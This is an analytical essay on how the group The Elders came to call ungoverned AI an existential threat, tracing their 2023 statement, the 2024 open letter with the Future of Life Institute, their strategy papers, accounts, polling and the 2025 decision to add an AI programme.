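# The Elders and ungoverned AI as an existential threat

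## Who The Elders are and what they mean by an existential threat

The Elders are a group of former heads of state, senior officials and campaigners whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007 to work for peace and human rights. At the end of May 2023, after a board meeting in Seoul, they declared that artificial intelligence poses an existential threat to humanity "without proper global regulation". The group committed itself to little beyond this declaration. In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo promised only that members would monitor the field and explore ways to respond. In February 2024 The Elders listed AI with the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but the board did not give it a programme of its own until October 2025.

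### Members, methods and money

Mandela launched The Elders on his 89th birthday, 18 July 2007. Their co-founders include Graça Machel, Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, the former US president Jimmy Carter and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Brown (2025) reported in *I was given a masterclass by the world’s most secretive peacemakers* that several of them had met two months earlier at Ulusaba, the businessman Richard Branson's game reserve in South Africa. Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel are still the group's patrons.

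The Elders now have eleven active members. Seven have led a country: Gro Harlem Brundtland (Norway), Helen Clark (New Zealand), Elbegdorj Tsakhia (Mongolia), Ellen Johnson Sirleaf (Liberia), Robinson, Juan Manuel Santos (Colombia) and Zedillo. The others are Machel, who was Mozambique's first education minister; Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a Jordanian diplomat and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Hina Jilani, a Pakistani lawyer; and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese gynaecologist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The group's profiles mention medicine, law and economics, but no work in computing. The experience they bring to AI is in governing and in negotiating with other governments.

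The group is legally a British charity, and its members are the trustees. The board appoints new members for their skills, track record and experience, and aims for a balance of regions and of men and women. Each year the longest-serving third of the trustees retire, though the board may reappoint them. Sitting Elders therefore choose their own successors, with no say for any government or electorate. The group also tries to keep some distance from official roles. According to The Elders' *Kofi Annan biography*, Annan stood aside from the group for six months in 2012 while he served as the UN and Arab League envoy on Syria.

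The Elders hold no public office as a group and cannot pass laws, sign treaties or inspect laboratories, so all their work is persuasion. The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* divides this work into private diplomacy, public advocacy and partnerships. Private diplomacy means confidential talks with serving leaders, in which members offer advice or help broker an agreement. Public advocacy covers statements, speeches, newspaper articles and, increasingly, video. Partnerships with campaign groups, think tanks and academics inform the group's positions and help them reach more people than its own channels would. The joint AI campaign of 2024 was one such partnership.

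How well this works is hard to establish because most of the evidence comes from the group itself. The Elders' *Annual Review 2024* describes one fairly clear case. In May 2024 members encouraged Brazil's finance minister, Fernando Haddad, to have a climate scientist address the G20 finance ministers, and he then invited the meteorologist Carlos Nobre to their July meeting. The group's influence on the international pandemic agreement is less clear. Members lobbied for it in private and in print. The World Health Assembly failed to conclude the agreement in 2024 but adopted it in May 2025, and the head of the World Health Organization sent the Elders a formal letter of thanks. The letter is good evidence that they took part, but it does little to show that the agreement needed them.

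In his foreword to the 2025 review, The Elders' chief executive, Alistair Fernie, wrote that he often hears that moral authority does not work on leaders who have no respect for it, and he granted that there was truth in this. AI adds another difficulty, because the group has access mainly to governments. In their AI Principles for Leaders of September 2026, The Elders complained that a small number of mostly private companies, concentrated in two countries, are shaping the technology.

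It is also a small organisation. In 2024 it had an income of £3.6 million, spent £3.9 million and employed an average of 20 staff, seven of them on programmes. In 2025 its income was the same and staff numbers rose by one. Members are unpaid, but the charity spent about £504,000 on travel for twelve of them in 2024. Its money comes from foundations and private donors. The Dutch Postcode Lottery gave about £428,000 in 2024, and on its *Advisory Council* page the group thanks council members, including Branson, for donations that let it work independently. One risk the trustees list is that outsiders may not see the group as truly global and independent.

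The group has seven programme staff to cover all its subjects, so it draws on outside experts for technical knowledge. On AI it turned to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and to Kate Kallot, founder of the AI company Amini, who set out the issue in a campaign video.

Robinson chaired The Elders from 2018 to the end of October 2024, the period in which they took up AI. She had been president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and in the 2023 statement she treated the safety and accountability of AI as "political and moral imperatives" as well as technological and commercial issues. Ban Ki-moon was deputy chair from 2018 until June 2025 and is now an Elder Emeritus (a retired member who keeps the title). He is a former secretary-general of the United Nations, through which the group wants an AI treaty to come, and he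 hosted the Seoul meeting. In 2020 he and Robinson helped unveil the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. At the unveiling they warned about "disruptive new technologies" along with nuclear weapons and climate change. Santos, chair since 1 November 2024, negotiated the end of a war in Colombia that had lasted more than fifty years. His experience of negotiating between enemies is relevant to the group's later demand that the United States and China open negotiations on AI safety standards.

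### "Existential threat"

In their *Strategy 2023-2027*, published in January 2023, The Elders use "existential threat" for dangers that "put all humanity at risk" and require a collective response. They wrote that *some* of these threats jeopardise the existence of human life, which implies that a threat may qualify without risking extinction. They kept conflict as a fourth area of work and described it as a threat in itself and a risk factor for the others, but they did not class it as an existential threat.

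Researchers who study existential risk usually use a narrower definition, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an existential threat is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. This includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but not a terrible disaster that is temporary. The Elders cited Covid-19, which killed millions and cost trillions, when they argued that the world already feels the impact of existential threats. Covid-19 falls far short of the researchers' definition, and a pathogen would have to be far deadlier to meet it.

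In his message for the 2024 review, Santos came closer to the narrow definition used in research, which depends on the harm being permanent. He wrote that the climate and nature crisis, nuclear weapons, unregulated AI and pandemics could each cause "catastrophic, irreparable damage to our planet" if leaders do not work together. He did not say how much damage he had in mind or why it would be beyond repair.

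The difference changes what The Elders have to show about AI, because in their usage AI can be an existential threat even if no AI system ever escapes human control. The dangers spelled out in the 2023 statement are an accidental nuclear launch, an engineered pandemic and misuse by terrorists or governments. In the first two, AI worsens a threat that was already on the group's list. *Artificial Intelligence*, the page for the programme The Elders launched in 2026, likewise gives AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons as its examples of existential threats, and lists mass unemployment, misinformation and inequality as further risks. Loss of control does appear in the first of the AI Principles, which holds that AI must never threaten people's "very existence" and "must never control humans".

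The term "existential threat" is broad, which makes it imprecise. The 2023 statement gives no probability or date for the threat. It does not indicate whether AI is a greater or smaller danger than climate change, only that both need governments to act together.

### "Ungoverned AI"

The Elders' campaign page, *Long-view leadership*, lists "the climate and nature crisis, nuclear weapons, pandemics and ungoverned AI" as existential threats. The group includes nuclear weapons without qualification and has argued since 2019 for a path to eliminating them, but it includes AI only when it is ungoverned. The same page says AI could bring huge benefits and locates the risk in its "rapid, ungoverned development", so the remedy that follows is public rules for the technology rather than its abolition.

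Robinson gave the clearest account of what would count as governed AI in a statement that The Elders published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. She welcomed the collaboration there, particularly between the United States and China, but objected that the commitments remained voluntary and asked for "binding, globally agreed regulations". She also praised the European Union's AI Act but concluded that governments were still struggling to keep up. By that standard, a good law in one region helps but is not enough. The Elders had already asked for more than "uncoordinated national responses" in their 2023 statement.

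The group's terms vary. The 2023 statement and Zedillo's newsletter use "uncontrolled AI", Santos's message uses "unregulated AI", and The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* refers only to "the emerging risks of AI". "Uncontrolled" can mislead, because AI researchers also use it for a system that its own makers cannot steer. The Elders mostly mean that public authority over AI is missing. On their programme page, they even call the AI governance crisis a failure of political leadership and international cooperation, "not a technical challenge".

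That last claim seems to conflict with their earlier evidence. In 2023 they noted with alarm that chief executives of AI companies were admitting to building systems whose application no one fully understands. If that is right, part of the problem is technical, and even a regulator with full legal powers could not certify a system as safe when nobody knows how to check it. The two positions are consistent if governing includes the power to hold a system back until someone understands it. The 2023 statement suggests such a power by naming precaution as a principle, but it does not specify who would hold it or what would trigger it.

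### Spring 2023

The timing of the Seoul statement partly reflects the board's schedule. The board meets twice a year, and its last meeting before Seoul was in London in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first wave of powerful public chatbots arrived between the two meetings, after the trustees had approved their five-year strategy. Zedillo described this change, writing that "an additional existential threat" had become increasingly prominent since London.

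Two public appeals also appeared in that gap. The first came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges Action To Address AI, And Other Global Risks* describes the people behind it as AI experts and executives, and the letter carried weight partly because some of those asking for the pause worked in the field.

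The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Transcend Media Service's *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate ‘Risk of Extinction from AI’* (2023) counted 80 AI scientists and more than 200 other notable figures among the signatories. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short to open a discussion and show how many experts shared the worry, and they did not explain how the extinction would come about.

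The Elders responded almost at once with their own statement. It cites the Center's statement, and Robinson later dated it to May 2023, so it was published on 30 or 31 May. The Connaught Telegraph's *Members of The Elders to discuss risks to global security* (2023), an Irish press report of 6 June, is consistent with this, placing the Seoul meeting in the previous week and the AI statement just after it. All eleven members listed in the January strategy signed the statement.

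The Center compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and The Elders already worked on both threats in two of their three existential programmes. When they paraphrased the Center's statement, they wrote that its signatories identify AI as "a societal-scale risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war", leaving out the word "extinction". Whether or not the omission was deliberate, it reflects the broad sense of "existential".

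The Future of Life Institute also responded to the Center's statement. Its *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* called for intergovernmental bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and for national licensing that would require developers of the most powerful systems to prove them fit for release. The Elders used the same agency as a model. This is weak evidence that either group influenced the other, since The Elders had run a nuclear programme since 2019 and could easily have drawn the comparison themselves. The two groups differed on the pause. The Elders' statement asked for a treaty and a new safety agency, but did not ask laboratories to stop work. In February 2024 the two groups nevertheless issued a joint open letter, *Long-view leadership on existential threats*.

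## What the strategy papers and accounts show about when AI was added

When The Elders signed the open letter of February 2024, their five-year plan listed three existential threats, none of which was AI. They updated the plan that month but did not change the list. The group spent over a million pounds on a one-year project covering AI and three other dangers before the board gave AI its own programme in October 2025.

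### Three editions of one strategy

The Elders launched *Strategy 2023-2027* in January 2023 at the unveiling of the Doomsday Clock. The strategy has three programmes on existential threats (the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons) and a fourth on conflict. It mentions AI once, under nuclear weapons, in a list with hypersonic missiles and cyber capabilities. The Elders warn that these technologies leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which makes nuclear war by accident or miscalculation more likely. In the pages on pandemics, they warn of human-engineered pathogens, whether from war, terrorism or a laboratory leak, but do not connect them with AI. They made that connection about four months later, in the 2023 statement.

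The February 2024 edition has the same list and the same single mention. The Elders had changed little except the membership pages, which now listed Helen Clark as a member and Ricardo Lagos, the former president of Chile, as an Elder Emeritus. Lagos resigned as a trustee on 6 February, so the charity probably finished this edition within two weeks of the letter that The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (2024) published on 15 February. A lack of time therefore can't explain why the list leaves out the fourth threat.

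In March 2025 The Elders renamed the climate programme "climate and nature crisis", added Denis Mukwege and cut a reference to the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, which had already taken place. They left the sentence on AI unchanged, along with some outdated passages. The 2025 edition still describes The Elders as seeking to influence a climate finance goal "to be agreed by 2025", though governments had agreed that goal in Baku the previous November. The charity seems to have updated some details without reconsidering its strategy, so the absence of AI as a fourth threat is poor evidence that members had become less concerned about it. Still, they did rename a programme, so they could have changed the list.

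The annual reviews show the same split between the public campaign, which included AI, and the formal plan, which did not. The summary accompanying The Elders' *Annual Review 2023* lists the three threats and conflict as the group's focus, although the AI statement dates from that year. In the review for 2024, The Elders' *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats*, Santos names unregulated AI as a threat in his opening message, but the description of the strategy a few pages later lists only three threats.

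Later descriptions of what the strategy said about AI are unreliable. The strategy mentioned AI once, as a danger, and never presented it as a solution. But Claire Ireland, then the charity's director of programmes, told Manocha (2024), in *Interview with Claire Ireland (The Elders)*, that the strategy had not referred to AI at all. *Leadership on Existential Threats*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation page about a grant that began in March 2024, says that the strategy considers AI "as a potential threat, as well as a solution". The group's thinking had changed by 2024, and the foundation may have attributed the newer position to the older document.

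### Why the list was short

Ireland also explained in the interview why the board wanted so few priorities. In 2022 the group reviewed its previous strategy to see where members had made the most difference. It concluded that they did best at the multilateral level, where many governments negotiate together, and that a dozen people scattered across the world could not sustain work inside individual countries. It also found that they were "spread very thin" and "trying to do too much". The new strategy therefore had four priorities. Ireland is a fairly credible witness on this because she volunteered unflattering facts about the charity. For instance, she told Manocha that under the old strategy it had sometimes claimed impact it did not have.

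The same reasoning counted against adding AI. Ireland recalled that at one of the first board meetings after the launch, members felt that perhaps they had no comparative advantage in the field. The first meeting after the launch was in Seoul, so the doubt may have come up at the same meeting where The Elders declared AI an existential threat. The two views are compatible, since people can think a danger is grave and also think that others are better placed to deal with it.

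The board settled on a middle course in which members would consider how AI might affect their existing goals, particularly on nuclear weapons, and staff began to look at its effect on each programme. This matches the response Zedillo had promised after Seoul, which was to be spread across the programmes and the group's wider commitments, such as human rights. Ireland thought the four priorities would probably stay and pointed to the 2025 mid-term review as the time for any major change. Her interview is dated 2 February 2024, thirteen days before the open letter.

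The charity's rules partly explain how AI could be added to the campaign without being in the strategy. The board sets a five-year direction, but the chair and the chief executive agree objectives for each year. Experience had also made the staff wary of setting aims that were too specific. In 2023 they tried to win a global health threats council, but halfway through the year they found that negotiations were heading elsewhere, and they had no room to adjust. Ireland said they wrote looser aims for 2024.

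### The money

The Elders charged £1.096 million to a new line called "Existential Threats" in their 2024 accounts. The line was empty in 2023 and 2025.

| Charitable spending (£ thousand) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate and nature crisis | 919 | 809 | 885 |
| Pandemics | 558 | 523 | 577 |
| Nuclear weapons | 552 | 451 | 859 |
| Conflict | 818 | 885 | 1,188 |
| Existential threats | 0 | 1,096 | 0 |
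| Total | 2,847 | 3,764 | 3,509 |

For one year this project was the group's largest programme, at 29% of charitable spending. That money can't all be counted as AI spending, because the project covered all four threats in the open letter and the accounts don't break the cost down by threat. The project included a series of videos with experts on each threat and a poll of 10,000 people in five countries about existential threats in general. It also included a public discussion about climate in São Paulo and a larger gathering in New York with two panel dialogues, one on AI governance and one on nuclear disarmament. AI's share would be about £274,000 if the spending were split evenly between the four threats, though nothing in the accounts indicates that it was.

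Not all of the £1.096 million was extra activity, either. The charity allocates programme costs by how staff divide their time, then adds a share of overheads such as the office, finance and IT. Those overheads made up £479,000 of the new line. Spending on climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons fell by a combined £246,000 in the same year, while the number of programme staff stayed at seven, so perhaps a fifth of the project was existing effort under a new heading. Most of the rest was growth, since total charitable spending rose by £917,000.

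Donors gave about half the money, £554,000, as restricted funds, which the charity could spend only on this campaign. The other £542,000 came from general funds, which the trustees could have spent on any of their programmes, so it is the better measure of their commitment. But the campaign covered four threats, and AI may have been a large or small part of why they funded it.

The restricted money came from foundations, according to the notes to the accounts, which don't name them. The review includes thanks to donors to the work on long-view leadership, also without naming them. One of the donors was very probably Templeton World Charity Foundation, set up by the investor John Templeton. It awarded The Elders $258,871 for a year from 12 March 2024, for events and communications on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It had also supported the development of the five-year strategy.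 Its grant page lists Luke Upchurch, then The Elders' director of communications, as the project's director. The grant was worth about £200,000 at 2024 exchange rates, so about £350,000 of the restricted money must have come from elsewhere.

The project ended with the year. The charity explains in a note to its 2025 accounts, part of The Elders' *Learning from History, Leading for the Future*, that the project was a one-year effort and that the four permanent programmes had absorbed some of the work. Restricted income fell from £639,000 to £153,000, and all of the £153,000 was for climate and nuclear weapons. Spending on nuclear weapons work nearly doubled in the year of the 80th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

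AI therefore had no budget line in 2025, but work on it continued under other headings. The 2025 review covers most of this work in its pages on pandemics. At the Munich Security Conference, Clark worked on biosecurity and responsible innovation with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological risks. She signed a statement by prominent figures warning that AI could help someone misuse biology, for example to engineer a pathogen with pandemic potential, and she spoke to a working group of the Biological Weapons Convention. This arrangement treated AI as something that makes the group's existing threats worse, as Ireland had described, and left no obvious place for work on AI companies or an AI treaty.

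### The mid-term review of 2025

The review that Ireland had mentioned took place at the strategy's halfway point. It was meant to test whether the strategy still suited a changing world, check progress and find improvements. In July, Santos, Graça Machel, Zedillo and Clark met in Morocco with members of the Advisory Council and senior outside experts for what the charity calls a strategy brainstorm. According to Fernie, the chief executive, the four Elders concluded that the strategy was still relevant "with some refinements", and their colleagues agreed.

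In October, the full board met in London and decided to keep all four programmes and add a fifth, on AI. Fernie called this the biggest decision of the review. The Elders say they added AI because they had already done some work on it and because it fitted the strategy's concern with better leadership and international cooperation against existential threats.

Both reasons concern how well AI fits the group. Neither refers to anything AI systems had done or become able to do by 2025, and the board could have given both at the end of 2024. But they partly answer the earlier doubt about the group's comparative advantage. If AI is mainly a problem of political leadership, as the group holds, former presidents and UN officials have something to offer that computer scientists do not.

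The decision to add AI is harder to reconcile with the 2022 finding that members were spread too thin. The board did not close any programme to make room for AI. At the same meeting it resolved to argue more strongly for international law, to engage more on critical minerals and to develop a broader account of the causes of conflict. The charity planned to expand its capacity through new partnerships and to explore an endowment, but neither was in place. It does not seem to have budgeted for much growth either. At the end of 2024 it held £3.6 million in available reserves and estimated that this would cover just over ten months of the next year's budget. It gave the same figures a year later, which implies that the 2026 budget, with five programmes, was about the same size as the 2025 budget, with four.

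The board left the new programme's objectives to be set at its first meeting of 2026. They probably date from about May, because the board's spring meetings in the three previous years were all in May and the annual review, which Santos signed on 23 April 2026, describes the 2026 meeting as yet to come. The Elders launched the programme during 2026 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI and data for the public good. The 2025 accounts contain no restricted grant for AI, so spending on the programme should first appear in the 2026 accounts.

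It is much less clear who argued for the programme than when the board agreed to it. The four Elders in Morocco are the only members the charity says took part in the discussion before October. Mary Robinson, who had led the group's public work on AI as chair, was not among them. The charity does not name the outside experts. Staff influence is just as hard to trace, because Ireland left in May 2025 and her successor, Neil Briscoe, took up the post on 2 November, after the board had decided. The auditors list the trustees' minutes among the documents they read, so a written record of the October meeting presumably exists. In the annual review, the members give a single collective view and do not say who proposed the programme, who had doubts, or whether anyone asked again what The Elders could add on AI.

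## How The Elders argued the case in public

Before the board created an AI programme, The Elders made their public case mainly in the 2023 statement and the February 2024 open letter. They sounded less certain in the letter than in the statement.

### The 2023 statement

The Elders probably issued the statement on 31 May rather than 30 May. It cites the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which came out on Tuesday, 30 May (Goudarzi, 2023). It was already 1 p.m. in Seoul when Tuesday began in New York, and The Elders spent part of that afternoon with South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Robinson and Ban gave a newspaper interview in Seoul on Wednesday, 31 May. Kwon's (2023) report on the interview, *The Elders stress intergenerational collaboration in addressing global challenges*, quotes from the statement.

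*President Yoon pledges 'responsible, contributory diplomacy' to Elders*, from the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, covers North Korea, Ukraine and green technology but does not mention AI. Either the members did not raise AI with Yoon, the one head of state they are known to have met that week, or his office did not think it worth reporting.

The eleven signatories were Robinson, Ban, Machel, Brundtland, Elbegdorj, Zeid, Jilani, Johnson Sirleaf, Lagos, Santos and Zedillo. No outside expert signed with them.

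The Elders began with the benefits they expected from AI in health, education and development. They said the danger came from very fast progress without global rules. After describing nuclear, biological and malicious routes to catastrophe, they gave one sentence to democracy, human rights and equal treatment. They then argued that companies could not regulate themselves. They said that the permissive approach governments had taken to the internet was unfit for a technology with such potential consequences, and that the heads of AI companies were admitting they did not fully understand what they were building.

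Most of this is assertion. The January strategy had explained how new technology could lead to an accidental nuclear war, but the statement does not, nor does it explain how AI would help someone engineer a pandemic. The Elders relied for the scale of the danger on the Center's signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. But the Center had given no detail either, as The Journal pointed out. Former politicians can reasonably defer to specialists on a technical question, but this means their statement shows how far the alarm had spread and adds little to the reasons for it. Their argument that voluntary promises and separate national rules would not be enough was stronger, since that is a judgement about politics.

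Robinson compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945 and said AI could change how people organise society, conduct national politics and manage international affairs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AI is a turning point that calls for new institutions, and it fits the nuclear treaty and agency that The Elders took as models. It gives much weaker support to the claim that AI could kill on a nuclear scale. By the end of 1945 people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas the AI catastrophes in the 2023 statement were forecasts. Another difference is that governments built and owned the first bombs, while private companies build most advanced AI. Nuclear governance also developed slowly. The agency dates from 1957 and the treaty from 1968, by which time at least five countries had the bomb.

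Robinson had just put her name to a text that called AI an existential threat in its own right, but in her interview with Kwon's newspaper she described it as an obstacle to dealing with climate change. She said climate change would be "really seriously worsened by artificial intelligence unless we get it under control". She reasoned that AI would "supercharge" misinformation on social media and undermine elections, making it harder for the world to cope with climate change, "an existential threat, which we should be giving priority attention to".

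### The open letter

The open letter of 15 February 2024 is mostly about leaders. The Elders and the Future of Life Institute argued that humanity faces four grave threats and that the knowledge and resources to deal with them exist. What is missing, in their view, is political will or ability, because too many leaders prefer short-term fixes. They called the alternative long-view leadership and set out five principles for it:

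1. Look past the electoral cycle and act for people alive now and for later generations.
2. Accept that lasting answers take compromise and cooperation.
3. Show compassion for everyone, and make policy that respects people's equal dignity and rights.
4. Uphold international law, and accept that agreements last only with transparency and accountability.
5. Offer a hopeful vision of a shared future instead of exploiting old divisions.

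None of the principles mentions AI, and a government could apply them to pensions or housing. AI first appears in a short list of things that governments could begin at once. For pandemics, the authors asked for a treaty that countries were already negotiating. They asked for new arms control talks on nuclear weapons and, for the climate, an agreement on financing clean energy. On AI, they asked governments only to "start to build" global governance. This was the vaguest of the four requests, even though The Elders had proposed a treaty and an agency nine months earlier.

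The letter drew much of its weight from its signatories. All eleven members of the group signed, as did two retired Elders, Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Lakhdar Brahimi. Each threat had at least one co-signatory who knew it well. Christiana Figueres had led the UN climate negotiations, Joy Phumaphi co-chaired a board that monitors pandemic preparedness, and Mohamed ElBaradei had run the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed as AI scientists. Denis Mukwege signed as an outsider, about six weeks before he joined the board. The breadth is impressive, but signatories such as Figueres were not giving a professional opinion about AI.

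Counts of the signatures differ. Duncan's *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* reported more than 130 names on the day of publication, and The Elders later put the initial signatories at over 150, from nearly 60 countries. After the organisers opened the letter to the public, The Elders reported nearly 4,000 signatures in their review of 2024. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* shows only 2,672, although it is more recent, since it links to a declaration from March 2026. The institute may have removed signatures that it could not verify, or The Elders may have counted some collected elsewhere. Either way, the letter drew far less public support than the institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI training, which has 31,810 signatures, or its 2025 statement on superintelligence,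 which has 134,015.

The letter is also more cautious about AI than the statement was. Directly after a sentence about threats to life on earth, The Elders and the institute wrote that they "do not yet know how significant" the emerging risks of AI will be. They still listed ungoverned AI as one of four existential threats. The two positions are compatible because The Elders use "existential threat" broadly, but the 2023 statement gave no sign that its signatories were this unsure.

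The letter does not explain the change. The cautious wording may simply have been what people from climate, health and business could all sign. It probably did not come from the institute, which had called for a pause the year before.

This changed a few months later, when Robinson said after the AI Seoul Summit that ungoverned AI "poses an existential risk to humanity". On 21 October, all twelve members of The Elders at the time signed a second joint statement on AI, repeating that AI without proper global governance poses an existential threat, "as well as more immediate risks".

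### What Robinson and Ban said themselves

None of the three Elders who promoted the letter mentioned AI in the quotations released that day. Robinson said the world was "in grave danger" but could still "step back from the precipice", and Santos spoke of short-term agendas and the goal of net zero. Ban called for leaders who understand existential threats, for a revival of multilateralism and for respect for international law. Tegmark mentioned AI, but only to say that everyone should share its benefits.

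Ban's views on AI are hard to find. He signed the 2023 statement, the letter and both of the group's joint texts on AI from the autumn of 2024. In the Seoul interview he talked about carbon neutrality and the money that rich countries had promised to poorer ones. Kwon reported that he and Robinson both worried that AI could aggravate the climate crisis, but quoted only Robinson on it. InsiderPH's *Ban Ki-moon* reports that in a speech at a business forum in November 2025 he listed AI's "risks and opportunities" with climate change and geopolitical tension as urgent challenges, but it includes no argument from him about AI. His absence from the group's AI texts of 2026 doesn't suggest disagreement, because he had already retired from the board.

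Robinson, by contrast, raised the subject repeatedly. On 19 March 2024 she and Tegmark published an article in *Le Monde* that set out the letter's main demands. The passage The Elders reprinted in their annual review is about reforming the multilateral system to make it fairer and "fit for the 21st century", which they thought would let countries confront escalating risks. That September, she opened The Elders' event in New York before the UN Summit of the Future, and Tegmark gave a talk there on the risks from nuclear weapons and AI.

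In October 2025 Robinson went further than The Elders ever have as a group by signing the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes her. The release is dated March 2026, but The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) had named her as a signatory on 27 October.

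Robinson said she signed because the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She did not mention extinction, and she praised AI's promise for human rights, equality and the planet. The release identifies her as a former president of Ireland, without mentioning The Elders, and names no other active member of the group. Her signature is therefore good evidence of her own position but not of the group's. In their AI Principles of September 2026, The Elders wrote that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on the most ambitious systems.

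Robinson hosted three of the six episodes of *ProHuman*, the podcast that The Elders launched with its AI programme in 2026. In each episode of the podcast, a collaboration with the magazine *Foreign Policy* and the Future of Life Institute, an Elder questions an expert. Robinson discussed with Bengio why countries can't manage AI's risks separately, and with Stuart Russell which uses and behaviours governments should ban and how they could verify a ban. She discussed with Julia Morse, an academic, whether the world needs new institutions for AI. Santos, Clark and Zeid hosted one episode each. The format suits a group with no technical specialists, because the experts explain the technology and the Elders ask what governments should do about it.

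### The five-country poll

The Elders also tried to show that the public shared their concern. In August 2024 the polling team of Portland, a communications consultancy, surveyed people for them in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' published summary, *Existential threats*, reports 10,659 respondents, but its figures for the five countries add up to 10,452.

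| Threat | Share who see it as a significant threat | International measure | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 76% | UN fund for loss and damage | 75% |
| Pandemics | 71% | Pandemic treaty | 77% |
| AI | 60% | More international governance | 65% |
| Nuclear weapons | 58% (as a source of insecurity) | Total disarmament | 69% |

Fewer people were worried about AI than about climate change or pandemics. The international remedy proposed for AI had the least support of the four, though a clear majority still backed it. The nuclear figure comes from a different question, so it isn't directly comparable. People were more worried about specific effects of AI than about AI in general, with 81% fearing that automation would cost jobs and 80% fearing AI-driven cyberattacks. Twenty-nine percent said they had little or no knowledge of AI's risks. None of the published figures concerns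 extinction or loss of control. The poll is fair evidence that people in these countries want more governance of AI, but it doesn't show whether they regard AI as an existential threat.

The Elders then overstated the results in their *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), which all twelve members and eight younger experts and activists launched at the New York event. They wrote that 76% agree climate change "is our greatest threat", but according to the summary, those people had agreed only that it is a significant one. They also turned the 60% who see AI as a significant threat into 60% of people "around the globe" who see a potential threat to "jobs, security and even truth itself". The summary may have simplified the original questions, but if it is accurate, the group made its best-known finding sound much stronger than it was.

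### Present harms and existential risk

One objection to this way of arguing is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. On the day the Center published its extinction statement, Floreani (2023), in *Yes, you should be worried about AI*, complained of the hype around AI and argued that there was no need to speculate about how it might cause harm, because the past decade had already supplied "a mountain of evidence". In Le Monde's *L’appel d’une centaine d’ONG* (2025), about a hundred organisations, including Amnesty International and France's Ligue des droits de l'homme, wrote that AI as companies now develop it perpetuates discrimination, worsens inequality and damages the planet, and that leaders see little in it but growth and profit. They wanted regulation to start from human rights and environmental justice.

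The Elders reply that leaders have to deal with present problems as well as long-term ones. In the letter they asked for people with the moral strength to address "current concerns and long-term risks". Robinson added that taking the long view "does not mean global decision-makers should neglect the challenges we face today" and that it includes "delivering solutions for people struggling now".

The strength of this reply depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. Sometimes they don't. Independent testing of AI systems could catch both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and a law that holds developers liable could cover both kinds of damage. But a treaty against AI-assisted bioweapons does nothing for someone whom biased software rejected for a job, and national courts can help that person long before diplomats agree on a treaty. Time and attention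 are also limited, as The Elders found in their 2022 review, and the governments they address face the same limits on a larger scale.

The Elders' early texts give the critics some support. The 2023 statement has a single sentence on democracy, rights and equal treatment, and the letter does not name any present harm from AI. The group has since given present harms more attention. In *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a 2026 call to action, five members declared that "the harms are already visible". Kate Crawford, Alondra Nelson, Lucy Suchman and Maria Ressa, who are better known for work on AI's or social media's effects on society than for warnings about extinction, signed it alongside Bengio and Russell. Having signatories from both sides of the argument makes it easier to believe that the group takes both present harms and the risk of extinction seriously.

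The critics are right that the evidence for AI's present harms is stronger, but this is a reason to address those harms first. It doesn't show that AI will never do anything worse.

### Whether AI belongs with the other three threats

The letter's single diagnosis, that leaders think too short-term and cooperate too little, fits climate change best, because the costs of cutting emissions fall on today's voters and many of the benefits go to people not yet born. The diagnosis fits pandemics nearly as well, since spending on preparedness looks wasteful until an outbreak comes. It fits nuclear weapons less well. Governments keep them largely because they fear each other, and a leader with a very long view could still conclude that keeping them is safer. AI involves some of both short-term thinking and mutual fear. Companies and countries race because each expects to lose by slowing down alone,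 so patience from one government would not be enough. The letter's second principle, on compromise and collaboration, is therefore more useful for AI than its first.

The claim that the knowledge to solve these problems already exists is weaker for AI than for the others. Engineers know how to build wind farms, and health officials know how to monitor for new diseases. But part of the AI problem is technical, and nobody has yet found a method for making an AI system safe, so political will isn't enough to solve it.

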